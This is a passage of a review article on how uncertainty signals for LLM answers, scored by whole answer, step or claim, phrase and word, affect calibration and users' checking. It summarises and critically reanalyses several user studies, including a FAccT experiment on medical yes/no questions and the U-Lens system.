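| Phi-4 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

The scores for answers and facts came from agreement between ten samples, while the models stated the score for the whole reasoning, so that column also differs in method. Fact-level scores still did better than answer-level scores when the models stated both, and also on 300 questions in English. But this task favours fine signals, because a high score for the answer is appropriate when the answer is right, even if a supporting fact is wrong. The results therefore don't show that step-level scores are better at detecting wrong answers.

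Fact-level scores also miss some errors that people would find hard to spot. Ishii and colleagues examined 90 false facts that had received full confidence. In 49%, the model got a number or date slightly wrong, such as 1873 instead of 1871, and in 38% it confused similar names or things. Stating a dose as 40 mg instead of 20 mg could easily be such an error.

Having a model score the facts behind its answer can help even if users see only the score for the whole answer. When models also had to list and score their evidence, the calibration error of their answer scores fell from 0.23 to 0.17 for GPT-4.1-mini and from 0.42 to 0.24 for Llama 4 Maverick, but rose slightly for Phi-4, from 0.14 to 0.16.

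Claim-level scores can be better calibrated than whole-answer scores but worse at separating right from wrong. In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026) split answers into claims, scored them and adjusted the scores using questions with known answers. For GPT-4o on trivia, the calibration error was 0.006, compared with 0.090 for a simple score based on the probability of the whole answer. But the AUROC, which measures how well the scores separate right from wrong, was lower, at 0.623 against 0.765. On questions built around common misconceptions, the claim-level calibration error rose to 0.412 because the model was confident about false claims. The researchers conclude that such questions need an outside check, such as a search for evidence.

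Results from newer models are promising but sparse. Meyer and colleagues asked DeepSeek Flash for 100 claims about people's lives, each with a confidence score. For the 88 claims they could settle from Wikipedia, the scores had an AUROC of 0.884. But only five of those claims were false, and one of them had a score of at least 90%.

### Names, numbers and single words

Signals become less reliable for smaller parts of long answers. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on a benchmark called SALT. Each task has one correct long answer, such as the product of two matrices, so a program can check every part exactly. The researchers compared uncertainty scores for the smallest meaningful parts, such as one number in a matrix, with scores for whole lines.

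When the researchers pooled all the answers, confidence scores separated right from wrong more accurately for lines than for small parts. Pooling makes the task easier, because a score can do well just by being lower on hard questions. A user reading one answer needs to know which of its parts are wrong. Within single answers, the AUROC for small parts was between 0.45 and 0.7 for many models, often little better than chance. Calibration changed much less with unit size, so a display could have reasonable percentages overall and still mark the wrong places.

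Amit and colleagues compared otherwise similar models with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy by 78% in relative terms but made the ranking worse, lowering the AUROC by 23%. Errors also tended to follow one another. Once 15% of the earlier parts were wrong, the next part was right only about half the time. A warning that covers everything after a likely first error might therefore be more useful than separate marks. However, SALT's tasks are artificial, and its findings transferred only partly to other benchmarks.

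In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), Obeso, Arditi and colleagues tried to detect invented names, dates and citations in ordinary prose written by two Llama 3 models. Token probabilities and sampling reached AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.94 on short trivia answers, but at most 0.76 on long ones. *IUQ* (2026) likewise reports that token-based methods become less effective as answers get longer.

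Obeso and colleagues did better with probes, small classifiers trained to detect errors from a model's internal activity, which reached 0.85 to 0.91 in long answers. Probes need training data and access to that activity, although a probe on one model could also detect errors in another model's text. They target invented details, so they can miss a false connection between two real people or events.

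### Where a finer display would show mostly noise

Suppose a long answer contains 100 names and dates, ten of them wrong, and the designer accepts false alarms on 10% of the correct ones. Obeso and colleagues measured the detection rates below for Llama 3.3 70B on long factual answers.

| Signal | Errors marked | Correct items marked | Share of marks that are errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token uncertainty (entropy) | 3 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 25% |
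| Best probe | 7 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 44% |

Even the token-based marks are better than checking at random, which would find an error 10% of the time. But a user who treats unmarked text as safe would miss seven of the ten errors. This example also marks only names and dates, and shading every word would add marks caused by synonyms, changes of subject and function words.

Whole-answer scores are now good enough to help users choose which answers to check, if tests on the particular model show that its scores vary and that wrong answers score lower. Scores for separate claims are worth showing when an answer rests on a few distinct facts, but they are poor at detecting claims that are nearly right and common misconceptions. Raw token probabilities are mostly noise for single words in long prose. A designer who wants to mark single words should mark only names, numbers and dates, and use a trained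 detector. Most measurements of scores for claims and smaller units did not use the latest models, so a developer would need to repeat them before relying on a fine-grained display.

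## The experiment that compared three unit sizes

Villavicencio and colleagues presented their experiment in June 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. They randomly assigned 192 people to four groups of 48. One group saw a chatbot's answers with no uncertainty signal, and the other three saw the same answers with a whole-answer, step-level or word-level signal.

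### The questions and answers

Each participant answered eight yes/no medical questions in random order. The questions had definite answers, but most people could not recall them or find them with a quick search. One was whether US regulators had approved the drug dupilumab for asthma before approving it for chronic rhinosinusitis, a lasting inflammation of the nose and sinuses. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, had answered the questions in advance, four correctly and four incorrectly, so anyone who accepted every answer would have scored 50%.

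All four groups saw the same answer text. It was usually two paragraphs long, with links to sources below it and a Google search panel on the same page. After choosing yes or no, participants rated their confidence in the model's answer and in their own on a scale from 1 to 5. They also ticked what they had based their choice on: the AI, the links or their own search. The study software logged link clicks and searches.

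Some errors were easier to catch than others. One answer wrongly stated that regulators had approved spironolactone for treating acne, but one of its linked sources was titled "Off-label use of spironolactone in acne". "Off-label" means outside the approved uses, so a participant who knew the term could spot the error without opening a link. The dupilumab answer gave the two approvals in the wrong order and then explained at length why regulators would have put sinus disease first. Its links had titles such as "Mayo Clinic" and "MedlinePlus", so participants had to open them to check the answer.

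### The three displays

The whole-answer display was a single figure below the text, such as "Uncertainty: 87.0%", with a bar that filled with red to match.

For the step-level display, the model divided each answer into a central claim and several arguments, labelled each argument as supporting or attacking the claim, and gave each part a confidence score. The researchers then adjusted the scores with a method from earlier work on argument diagrams. Participants saw an interactive diagram with a box for each part and lines between them. They had an uncertainty score for each argument and a combined score for the overall conclusion, shown in the central claim's box.

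The word-level display shaded less probable words in darker red, and participants could move a slider to highlight only the words above a chosen level of uncertainty, such as 25% or 50%.

The researchers compared the three displays for each question and looked for obvious conflicts, such as low uncertainty for the whole answer but high uncertainty for every step. They wanted the displays to reflect what current methods produce, so they did not select answers based on whether the signals were accurate.

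### Agreement, accuracy and confidence

The table shows the main results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the group without a signal.

| | No signal | Whole-answer | Step-level | Word-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 67.4% (62.6–72.2) | 65.7% (60.9–70.5) | 66.9% (62.2–71.6) | 73.0%* (68.2–77.8) |
| Accuracy of final answers | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
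| Link clicks | 55.7% (45.0–66.4) | No significant change | 31.8%* (21.3–42.2) | No significant change |
| Searches | 34.2% (27.8–40.6) | No significant change | 24.7%* (18.4–31.0) | No significant change |
| Named the AI as a basis for the answer | 67.5% (62.7–72.3) | 64.7% (59.9–69.6) | 74.3%* (69.6–79.0) | 63.5% (58.7–68.3) |
| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 4.25 (4.16–4.35) | 4.09* (4.00–4.19) | 3.96* (3.87–4.06) | 4.16 (4.07–4.26) |
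| Confidence in the model's answer (1–5) | 3.58 (3.43–3.72) | 3.50 (3.35–3.64) | 3.44 (3.30–3.58) | 3.62 (3.47–3.76) |

Word-level shading made people accept more of the model's answers, whether or not they were right. Agreement rose from 82.7% to 88.6% on right answers and from 51.7% to 57.3% on wrong ones, a total increase of less than half a question per person. Half of the answers were right, so the two increases offset each other and accuracy stayed about the same.

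The researchers suggest that the shading reassures people about the text word by word. This is plausible if people take unshaded text as approved, but the study did not test it. The shading was also poorly suited to these questions. In the answer that begins "Fever is not a common symptom of Jock Itch", the verdict depends mainly on the word "not", which is only one of well over a hundred scored words.

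Whole-answer and step-level signals did not change agreement, but they lowered people's confidence in their own answers by 0.16 and 0.29 points, respectively. This could be an improvement, because participants were overconfident. Those who saw no signal rated their confidence above 4 out of 5 on average, yet about a third of their answers were wrong. One participant reported checking carefully and being very confident, but got half of the questions wrong.

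Average confidence in the model's answers did not differ significantly between the groups. But a good uncertainty signal should raise confidence in right answers and lower it in wrong ones, and an overall average can't show whether that happened. The next table gives confidence in right and wrong answers separately.

| | Confidence in right answers | Confidence in wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
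| No signal | 4.20 | 2.80 | 1.40 |
| Whole-answer | 3.91 | 3.09 | 0.82 |
| Step-level | 3.72 | 3.15 | 0.57 |
| Word-level | 4.14 | 3.18 | 0.96 |

People without a signal distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than any of the three groups that had one. The researchers do not discuss this pattern. They report that the difference did not vary significantly between conditions, but the analysis plan they describe limits that test to the groups with a signal. The comparison with the baseline is therefore unplanned, and it rests on only eight questions, although all three groups with a signal did worse than the baseline.

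### Links and searches

Only the step-level display reduced external verification. Link clicks fell from 55.7% to 31.8% and searches from 34.2% to 24.7%. Participants in this group were also more likely to name the AI as a basis for their answers.

The next table shows how the checks were split between right and wrong answers. Its figures are probably clicks and searches per 100 answers.

| | Link clicks, right answers | Link clicks, wrong answers | Searches, right answers | Searches, wrong answers | Wrong answers rejected |
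|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 47.5 | 66.7 | 21.7 | 33.3 | 52.8% |
| Whole-answer | 39.3 | 85.1 | 26.5 | 33.2 | 43.7% |
| Step-level | 20.2 | 36.6 | 14.8 | 31.6 | 49.4% |
| Word-level | 37.6 | 60.8 | 35.4 | 37.2 | 41.7% |

The researchers label the clicks and searches as percentages, but the confidence interval for 85.1 runs from 67.0 to 103.3, and a share of answers cannot exceed 100%. They most likely counted every click, including several on the same answer. The headline figures of 55.7% and 31.8% are probably counts too, because they are close to the averages of the two link columns (57.1 and 28.4). If so, people without a signal clicked a link on fewer than 56% of questions.

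In the whole-answer and step-level groups, people checked wrong answers significantly more than right ones. Those who saw the whole-answer signal clicked more than twice as many links under wrong answers as under right ones, and reported more searching (51.2% versus 39.7%). Those who saw the step-level signal clicked and searched about twice as much when the model was wrong. The researchers found no significant differences of this kind in the word-level group or the group without a signal.

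Even so, people in all four groups clicked links more often when the answer was wrong. Those without a signal clicked 40% more often, so something other than the signal must have prompted some of the extra clicks. The wrong answers may have sounded less plausible. They may also have had worse links, which would send people from one source to the next.

The step-level display reduced checking more on right answers than on wrong ones. Compared with no signal, searches fell by about a third on right answers but by only 5% on wrong ones. Clicks and searches together fell by about half on right answers and by about a third on wrong ones. About 66% of this group's checks were on wrong answers, compared with 59% without a signal, 64% with the whole-answer signal and 57% with word-level shading. Checking at random would have given 50%. This slightly better targeting fits the cost-benefit reading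 of fewer checks, but the step-level group still made far fewer checks on wrong answers than the group without a signal.

The whole-answer group clicked the most links under wrong answers but rejected only 43.7% of those answers, fewer than the group without a signal. The researchers conclude that prompting people to think critically is not enough when a task is too hard for them. Poor links may also have contributed. People in the whole-answer group were less likely to name the links as a basis for their decision when the model was wrong (50.7% against 64.6%), although they had clicked more of them.

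A study by Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), *The Decision to Verify*, also suggests that ordinary web searches don't reliably correct a chatbot's mistakes. They gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was right half the time. A browser extension recorded which pages the participants opened. People who consulted another AI source were more accurate, but those who used traditional web search were not. Search results are often misleading on the kind of questions the study used, so checking may work better on simpler facts.

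### What participants said about the displays

Many participants in every group said they treated the model's answer as a starting point, often because chatbots had misled them before. Broken or irrelevant links made some people more suspicious. The researchers think this scepticism may explain why adding a signal changed so little, and they note that the prominent search panel may also have encouraged checking.

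Participants mostly liked the whole-answer and step-level displays but were more divided on the shading. Some called it an "attention guide" that helped them find what to check, while others called it "visual noise" and found the text harder to read.

People often took high uncertainty as a cue to slow down. One participant in the whole-answer group wrote, "At around 50%, I had to really dig". Another, in the word-level group, wanted to double-check answers with many red words. But several people didn't understand where the scores came from, and some noticed that the model's certainty didn't always match the quality of its answers. They were then less willing to base a decision on the scores.

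Twelve people in the step-level group said they had not verified the answers, compared with five in the whole-answer group and four in the word-level group. Some trusted the AI. Others thought the answer was reliable and complete, including one in the step-level group who said the tool had summarised "all key information".

### Did the diagram replace outside checking?

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the step-level display as a form of "internal verification", judging the answer by its arguments and their scores and then seeing less need to open a source. The comments support this, as does the higher share of people who named the AI as a basis for their answers. Time per question did not differ significantly between the groups, so people in the step-level group may have spent time on the diagram that others spent on links and searches.

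A detailed display can plausibly have this effect because it looks like the result of a check. It lists and weighs the arguments for and against a claim, which is much of what a careful reader would do. But in this experiment the same model produced the claim, the arguments and the scores. A diagram like this can expose a weak argument or a contradiction, but is much less likely to expose a false fact, because a model that has an approval date wrong will probably use the same date in its supporting arguments.

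The replacement did no measurable harm in this study. People accepted 51.9% of wrong answers with the step-level display and 51.7% without a signal. But outside checks seem to have caught few errors in any group, so skipping them would have made little difference. When a patient leaflet could settle the question in a minute, the same fall in checking could lead people to accept more wrong answers.

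People can find an error using only the display if it contains the information they need. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) reports a controlled study in which three interactive formats, including a graph, helped people verify a model's reasoning more accurately and quickly than plain step-by-step text did. A reader can find a faulty inference by studying the steps, but can't tell whether an approval date is wrong just by looking at it.

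Counterarguments may also help people who can't check anything outside the display. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using difficult exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Participants who saw arguments for and against the model's answer accepted 46.9% of wrong answers, while those who saw the answer alone accepted 54.2%. Participants who saw both sides also accepted more right answers (67.7% against 60.4%). Showing only arguments for the answer increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Each group had only 25 people, so these differences are imprecise.

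The step-level diagram also included arguments against the claim, but it did not help people reject wrong answers. One possible reason is that the answer text, which every group read, already contained counterarguments on several questions. The diagram rearranged and scored this material but may have added little to it.

People may do better when a display includes outside evidence. In a fact-checking study in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants saw a claim and the model's verdict and certainty, and some also saw an explanation. The explanations did not increase over-reliance, and participants' comments suggest that they often used the evidence to spot persuasive but misleading explanations. The step-level diagram contained no such evidence, although links were available nearby.

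The experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues cannot show which part of the diagram reduced checking. The layout alone might make an answer look thorough, and a group that saw the same diagram without scores would have helped test this. The researchers also did not ask people whether they had used the diagram in place of a source, so the evidence that they did is indirect.

Differences between people are another possible explanation. Yazan and colleagues found that the decision to verify depended more on the user, including their prior trust in chatbots, than on the answer. Some people always checked and others never did. A few extra habitual checkers in one group of 48 could noticeably shift its average. The gap in link clicks between the step-level group and the group without a signal equals about 11 people clicking one link on every question. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap,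 because the researchers' statistical model allows for differences between people and the two confidence intervals do not overlap, but nobody has yet repeated the experiment.

### Useful information in the whole-answer scores

The researchers suggest that the signals may have failed to improve accuracy because LLMs are often overconfident. The scores in the study's appendix don't support this explanation for the whole-answer display. The table shows the result of rejecting every answer with a stated uncertainty above 50%, a calculation that is not part of the original study. It covers seven of the eight questions, including all four that the model got wrong.

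| Question | Model's answer | Uncertainty shown | Result of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did dupilumab receive approval for asthma before chronic rhinosinusitis? | No (wrong) | 87% | Rejects a wrong answer |
| Is there more antihistamine in Benadryl than in Rhinocort? | No (wrong) | 75% | Rejects a wrong answer |
| Is spironolactone an approved drug for acne? | Yes (wrong) | 55% | Rejects a wrong answer |
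| Is deep vein thrombosis a common side effect of Ocella? | Yes (wrong) | 42% | Accepts a wrong answer |
| Is uveitis a common symptom of ankylosing spondylitis? | Yes (right) | 52% | Rejects a right answer |
| Is fever a common symptom of jock itch? | No (right) | 21% | Accepts a right answer |
| Can an adult who has not had chickenpox get shingles? | No (right) | 7% | Accepts a right answer |

The rule gives the correct result on five of the seven questions. A user could apply it without medical knowledge, because an uncertainty above 50% on a yes/no question, taken literally, means that the opposite answer is more likely. The scores also rank the answers well. The wrong answer has the higher uncertainty in 11 of the 12 pairs of one wrong and one right answer, an AUROC of 0.92.

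Nor were the scores badly overconfident. Their average is 48%, and four of the seven answers (57%) were wrong.

The rule's advantage is clearest on wrong answers. It rejects three out of four, while the people who saw these scores rejected 43.7%. Over all eight questions, the rule would get five or six right (63% or 75%), compared with 61.7% for the participants. If it got five, it would barely beat them, because it would also reject two of the four correct answers.

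Seven questions are too few to show that the scores would work as well elsewhere, and the researchers had chosen the set to include a range of uncertainty levels. But the scores contained information about the wrong answers, and participants mostly failed to use it. One reason may be that an answer given with 87% uncertainty is confusing. A user may wonder why the chatbot didn't give the opposite answer, or may not realise that the number is the chance of an error. The comments suggest that people treated a high score as a reason to look further, but often accepted the model's answer when their search settled nothing.

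### Unit size, scoring method and picture

The main weakness of the design is that the displays differ in more than unit size. They also used different pictures and scoring methods. Only the step-level display labeled supporting and attacking arguments, and only the word-level display had a slider. Any of these could have produced the differences between groups.

Villavicencio and colleagues attribute this choice to "real-world constraints rather than a design oversight", and argue that a single format would have disadvantaged some unit sizes. They did keep the answer text the same, although different methods would normally produce different text.

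Among typical displays that a company might build, the results show that a diagram of scored arguments reduces outside checking more than a red bar does, but they do not show that scoring steps reduces checking more than scoring whole answers. To test unit size alone, researchers could show one group a percentage after each sentence and another group a single combined percentage of the same kind.

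### Many outcomes and modest effects

The researchers compared each display with the baseline on about ten measures of behaviour and opinion for each question, or about 30 comparisons in total. If the displays had no effect, on average one or two would reach significance by chance. Six did, so chance probably doesn't account for all of them, but it could account for one or two. The researchers report corrections for multiple testing in some secondary analyses, but not for these comparisons.

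The firmest results are that link clicks and self-confidence fell with the step-level display, because neither confidence interval overlaps with the baseline's. The intervals for searches overlap slightly. The claim that word-level shading increases agreement is less secure because the intervals overlap more, running from 68.2% to 77.8% with shading and from 62.6% to 72.2% without it.

The study could also have missed real effects. Its planned sample was large enough to detect a doubling of the odds of an outcome, but many useful effects are smaller. Accuracy was four points lower with the whole-answer signal than without a signal, which was not a significant difference, but the experiment was too small to rule out a real loss of several points or a small gain.

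### Figures that disagree

Several results differ between parts of the published study.

| Measure | One figure | Another figure |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with wrong answers, no signal | 51.7% | 47.2% |
| Link clicks with the step-level signal, right and wrong answers | 11.8% and 20.4% | 20.2% and 36.6% |
| Confidence in the model, no signal | 3.58 | 3.24 |
| Confidence in the model, step-level signal | 3.44 | 3.52 |
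| Odds ratio for searches, step-level signal against none | 0.81 as reported | 0.63 from the reported percentages |

The estimated harm from word-level shading depends on which figure is used for how often people without a signal accepted wrong answers. Shading raised over-reliance by 5.6 percentage points if that figure is 51.7%, and by 11.1 points if it is 47.2%, as in the breakdown by right and wrong answers. Some of the gap may come from statistical adjustment, since the 51.7% is an estimate from a model that accounts for differences between people and questions.

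The lower pair of link-click figures may be the share of answers on which people clicked at all, and the higher pair may be the total number of clicks. Both pairs show more clicking on wrong answers, so the conclusion holds either way.

The two analyses also disagree about confidence in the model, which matters more. In the main analysis, it was lowest in the step-level group and near the highest in the baseline group. In a later exploratory analysis, it was highest in the step-level group and lowest in the baseline group. The researchers use the exploratory figures to argue that the diagram raised people's confidence in the AI while lowering their confidence in themselves. Only the drop in self-confidence appears in both analyses. The breakdown by right and wrong answers agrees with the main analysis on confidence in the AI, so the claim that the diagram raised it is doubtful.

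The odds ratio compares the odds of searching with and without the signal. The reported ratio of 0.81 implies a weaker effect than the percentages do, but both show less searching with the step-level display.

### Questions, model and participants

Eight questions are few to generalize from, and one of them has a debatable answer. The researchers count "no" as the right answer to whether an adult who has not had chickenpox can get shingles. But according to the model's text, the virus in the chickenpox vaccine can later reactivate as shingles. An adult who has had the vaccine but not the disease could get shingles, so a participant who checked carefully might have answered "yes". The researchers would count this as under-reliance.

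All the answers came from one model, which is much weaker than those in use in late 2026, and half the answers were wrong. People who see errors less often may check less, whichever display they use. People may also learn how far to trust a signal over weeks of use, but the sessions in this experiment lasted only 24 minutes on average.

The participants lived in the United States, and nearly all had at least a bachelor's degree. None worked in medicine, and more than half used an LLM every day. Of the 275 people they recruited, the researchers excluded 83 for failing screening questions or attention checks. The remaining participants were probably more attentive than typical chatbot users, and they had no personal stake in the medical questions. Someone looking up their own prescription might check answers more often, with or without an uncertainty signal.

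## Experiments comparing marked words, marked phrases and lists of what to check

Villavicencio and colleagues varied the picture and the scoring method as well as the unit. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) came closer to isolating the unit by applying the same three styles of marking to single terms and to phrases. The researchers asked people for their opinions of the displays but did not measure whether they checked the answers.

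### Marked terms against marked phrases

The researchers ran two experiments at IBM, each with 104 employees. Participants saw a question, an answer and a source text that they were told to treat as accurate. In the first experiment, the question was which films Beyoncé had starred in and with whom, and the researchers wrote an answer that was about half wrong. In the second, 49 people saw a medical question and 55 saw a human resources (HR) question. The researchers took an LLM's correct answers to both questions and edited errors into them.

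The marks showed how well each part of the answer matched the source, on a scale from red to green. One style coloured everything, another coloured only the parts with low scores, and a third showed every score as a number. When answers were scored by phrase, one wrong term lowered the score of the whole phrase, whereas scoring by term lowered only that term's score.

Participants rated the plain answer first and then all six marked versions. For each, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the AI system and how easy it was to determine the answer's accuracy. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the plain answer.

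| Display | Trust, Beyoncé | Trust, medical/HR | Ease, Beyoncé | Ease, medical/HR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 2.63 | 2.75 | 4.29 | 4.81 |
| Phrases, everything coloured | 3.31* | 3.67* | 4.74* | 5.03 |
| Phrases, only low scores coloured | 3.22* | 3.38* | 4.53 | 4.58 |
| Phrases, numbers shown | 3.21* | 3.55* | 4.38 | 4.51 |
| Terms, everything coloured | 3.62* | 3.34* | 4.72* | 4.23* |
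| Terms, only low scores coloured | 3.49* | 3.18* | 4.88* | 4.44 |
| Terms, numbers shown | 3.54* | 2.94 | 4.32 | 3.57* |

In the experiment with the Beyoncé answer, people gave higher trust ratings to marked terms than to marked phrases (3.54 against 3.25, averaged over the three styles). In the experiment with the medical and HR answers, they gave higher trust ratings to phrases (3.53 against 3.15). Ratings for ease of checking did not differ significantly between terms and phrases for the Beyoncé answer, but people rated phrases clearly easier to check for the other two (4.71 against 4.08). Marking terms with numbers made the medical and HR answers seem harder to check than leaving them as plain text.

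Do and colleagues suggest that too many marks may have overwhelmed people. The Beyoncé answer had 10 marked terms, the medical answer had 17, and the HR answer had 39. The share of marked terms that were wrong also fell, from half to about a third. A reader of the HR answer therefore had to look past about 26 correct terms to find 13 wrong ones.

This explanation is plausible, but the data only partly support it. If the number of marks caused the problem, terms should have fallen further behind phrases in the longer HR answer than in the medical one. The gap did not differ significantly between the two answers, although with about 50 people per question the experiment could easily have missed a difference. People did find the marked versions of the HR answer harder to check than those of the medical answer (4.07 against 4.71), but the researchers think this is because the HR answer was longer.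 The ease ratings for the three styles fit the explanation a little better. In both experiments, colouring only the low scores had the highest average for terms, and colouring everything had the highest for phrases. Clutter may therefore be a problem mainly for small units, but these differences between styles were not significant.

The meaning of "term" also changed. In the Beyoncé answer, some phrases, such as "musical comedy", counted as one term, whereas in the later experiment nearly every term was a single word, apart from names. Someone can look up whether a film is a musical comedy, but it makes little sense to check "musical" and "comedy" separately. The researchers also set the scores by hand in the earlier experiment, while in the later one a program scored each edited part by comparing its meaning with the original. Either change could have contributed to the reversal.

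People's stated preferences were more stable. In the Beyoncé experiment, 52.9% preferred marked phrases and 26.9% marked terms, even though marked terms had received higher trust ratings. In the later experiment, participants ranked seven displays. Their favourite was phrases with everything coloured, and their least favourite was terms with numbers, which ranked just below plain text.

Do and colleagues recommend colouring every phrase when user preference is the main goal, and conclude that this also makes answers easier to check than plain text. Only the Beyoncé experiment supports that conclusion, because the difference in the later experiment was not significant. In addition, everyone rated the plain answer first, so they had already had a chance to compare the answer with its source before rating a marked version. This could have made any later version seem easier to check.

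### Higher trust in an answer that is half wrong

With the Beyoncé answer, every kind of marking raised trust, although about half of the answer was wrong. The increase may be reasonable, because people were asked about their trust in the AI system, and a system that marks its own errors may deserve more trust than one that does not. But the ratings can't show whether people also became more willing to believe the text, which would leave them worse off.

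The researchers argue that the marks helped people adjust their trust in the right direction. Of the 104 people in the Beyoncé experiment, 87 had rated the plain answer's accuracy at 4 or below, and their average trust rose once they saw the marks. Average trust fell among the 17 who had given higher ratings. The later experiment had the same pattern. Some of this change would probably happen without any marks, because people who give unusually high or low ratings tend to give more ordinary ones the next time.

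The marks were far more accurate than those a chatbot could normally provide, because the researchers knew the right answers when they produced the scores. The participants never had to find an error or decide which claims to accept, so the experiments do not show whether marking phrases would help people do either.

### U-Lens and its list of doubtful items

Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *U-Lens*, did record people's checks, and they question whether a display should use a single unit, such as the word or the sentence. They first asked 12 people who used LLMs every day to read long answers and highlight whatever seemed doubtful. The participants marked words, sentences and whole passages, as well as conflicts between statements. One noticed that an answer said something had been observed in 1054 but first detected in 1968. A signal that scores each word separately could easily miss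 this conflict, because each date may look plausible by itself.

The kind of doubt also affected what people wanted to do next. For a specific name or date, they usually wanted to search the web, and for a vague explanation, they preferred to ask the model. When they doubted a whole passage, they rarely wanted to check every claim in it. They preferred to ignore the passage, compare it with another model's answer, or ask for a new version.

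The researchers then built U-Lens, which highlights doubtful items of all these sizes and lists them in order of priority. Selecting an item opens a card that explains what might be wrong and suggests what to do, such as searching for a source or asking another model. The priority of a word, sentence or passage depends on its risk of error, which a statistical model estimates from token probabilities and the item's length. The priority of a conflict depends on an LLM's confidence that it has found one.

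Eighteen people aged 18 to 26 tried both U-Lens and a simpler display, which used the same statistical model to label each sentence as having low, medium or high support. Participants imagined preparing an LLM's answer for a teammate in a group assignment, and had to make exactly five checks on it. They could open a Wikipedia page, which was the most common choice, or ask a model. Postponing a decision or rejecting an item from their own knowledge also counted as a check, so not every check used an outside source.

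The table shows averages per answer, with an asterisk for significant differences.

| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Total time (minutes) | 28.8 | 22.3* |
| Time per check (minutes) | 3.5 | 2.7* |
| Items inspected | 11.9 | 10.4 |
| Checks spent on items with no error (out of 5) | 1.75 | 0.13* |
| Accuracy of judgements on checked items | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Quality of the note to the teammate (0–5) | 2.75 | 3.59* |
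| Mental demand (1–7) | 5.56 | 3.94* |

U-Lens saved time, and nearly every check people made with it went to a real error. With sentence labels, about a third of the checks went to correct items. But people still misjudged more than a quarter of the items they checked with U-Lens, and the improvement in accuracy was not significant. After finding a doubtful claim, the user still has to work out whether it is true.

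The researchers do not report how many errors people recognised, but the averages set limits on the number. With U-Lens, people made about 3.6 correct judgements per answer, and at most 0.13 of those could have been about items with no error, so they recognised at least about 3.5 errors. With sentence labels, they made 3.1 correct judgements, so they recognised at most 3.1 errors. The gain from U-Lens was therefore at least about 0.4 errors per answer, and it could be much larger if many of the correct judgements with sentence labels were about items with no error.

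### Why U-Lens may do less well elsewhere

U-Lens's scores alone are not good enough to explain such accurate targeting. On 30 test answers, they had an AUROC of 0.73 for words, sentences and passages combined, and about 19% of these items were wrong. A list ranked by scores of that quality would normally have many correct items near the top. The researchers avoided nearly flawless answers when choosing ones for the study, and the LLM that looked for conflicts may have found errors that the scores missed. The researchers do not discuss the mismatch, and users might check more correct items in other answers.

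The sample may also be smaller than 18 people. An average of 0.13 wasted checks isn't possible with 18, because two wasted checks would give 0.11 and three would give 0.17. An average of 1.75 isn't possible with 18 either. Both figures fit a group of 16, so the researchers probably left two people out of this part of the analysis.

The comparison can't show that U-Lens did better because of its units, since U-Lens also ranked the items, explained them and suggested what to do, while the simpler display did none of this. The sentence scores were also weaker than the word scores (AUROC 0.65 versus 0.72), which put the sentence labels at a further disadvantage. Sixteen of the 18 participants said they used the priority list, scores or highlights to decide where to look first, and nine said that U-Lens made the problem within a sentence more concrete.

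Six participants worried that the list made their reading fragmented or led them to neglect the rest of the answer. One of them said that if an error appeared in an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Another, when not in a hurry, spent extra effort looking for problems that U-Lens had left out. Mei and colleagues did not report how many errors people missed in unmarked text, although missing such errors is the most likely drawback of a short list.

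### Explaining where the uncertainty comes from

The cards in U-Lens both locate and explain each doubt. An explanation could help a user settle a doubt, but it could also make a check seem unnecessary. The fact-checking study mentioned in the previous section tested explanations of this kind with 208 online participants. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, January 2026) reported the experiment, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis submitted in July, adds further analyses.

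Participants saw eight claims, each with a model's verdict (true or false) and its certainty as a percentage. They could open two evidence documents on the same page, and then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group saw an explanation of the verdict and another saw an explanation of the certainty. A control group saw only a sentence repeating the verdict and the percentage.

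The explanations of certainty came from a method introduced in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025). The method finds phrases in the claim and the evidence that agree or conflict, then has the model describe how they affect its certainty. In that paper, people rated its explanations as more helpful and informative than ones written without first finding these phrases.

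One claim in the experiment was that a windmill might never generate as much energy as it took to build. The model judged this false with 31% certainty. As evidence against the claim, its explanation cited a headline denying that a professor had said a windmill would "never generate" that energy. It also cited part of the same headline, "will 'never generate' the energy invested", as support for the claim. That phrase leaves out the "No" and "didn't" that reverse its meaning, so a reader who saw only the phrase could draw the wrong conclusion.

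An asterisk in the next table marks a significant difference from the control group.

| | Control | Verdict explained | Certainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a right verdict | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used a wrong verdict | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57%* | 55%* |
| Confidence in own decision (1–7) | 5.78 | 5.70 | 5.78 |
| Subjective reliance on the AI (10–50) | 32.0 | 33.9 | 33.4 |
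| Helpfulness of the explanation (1–5) | 3.32 | 3.88* | 3.80* |

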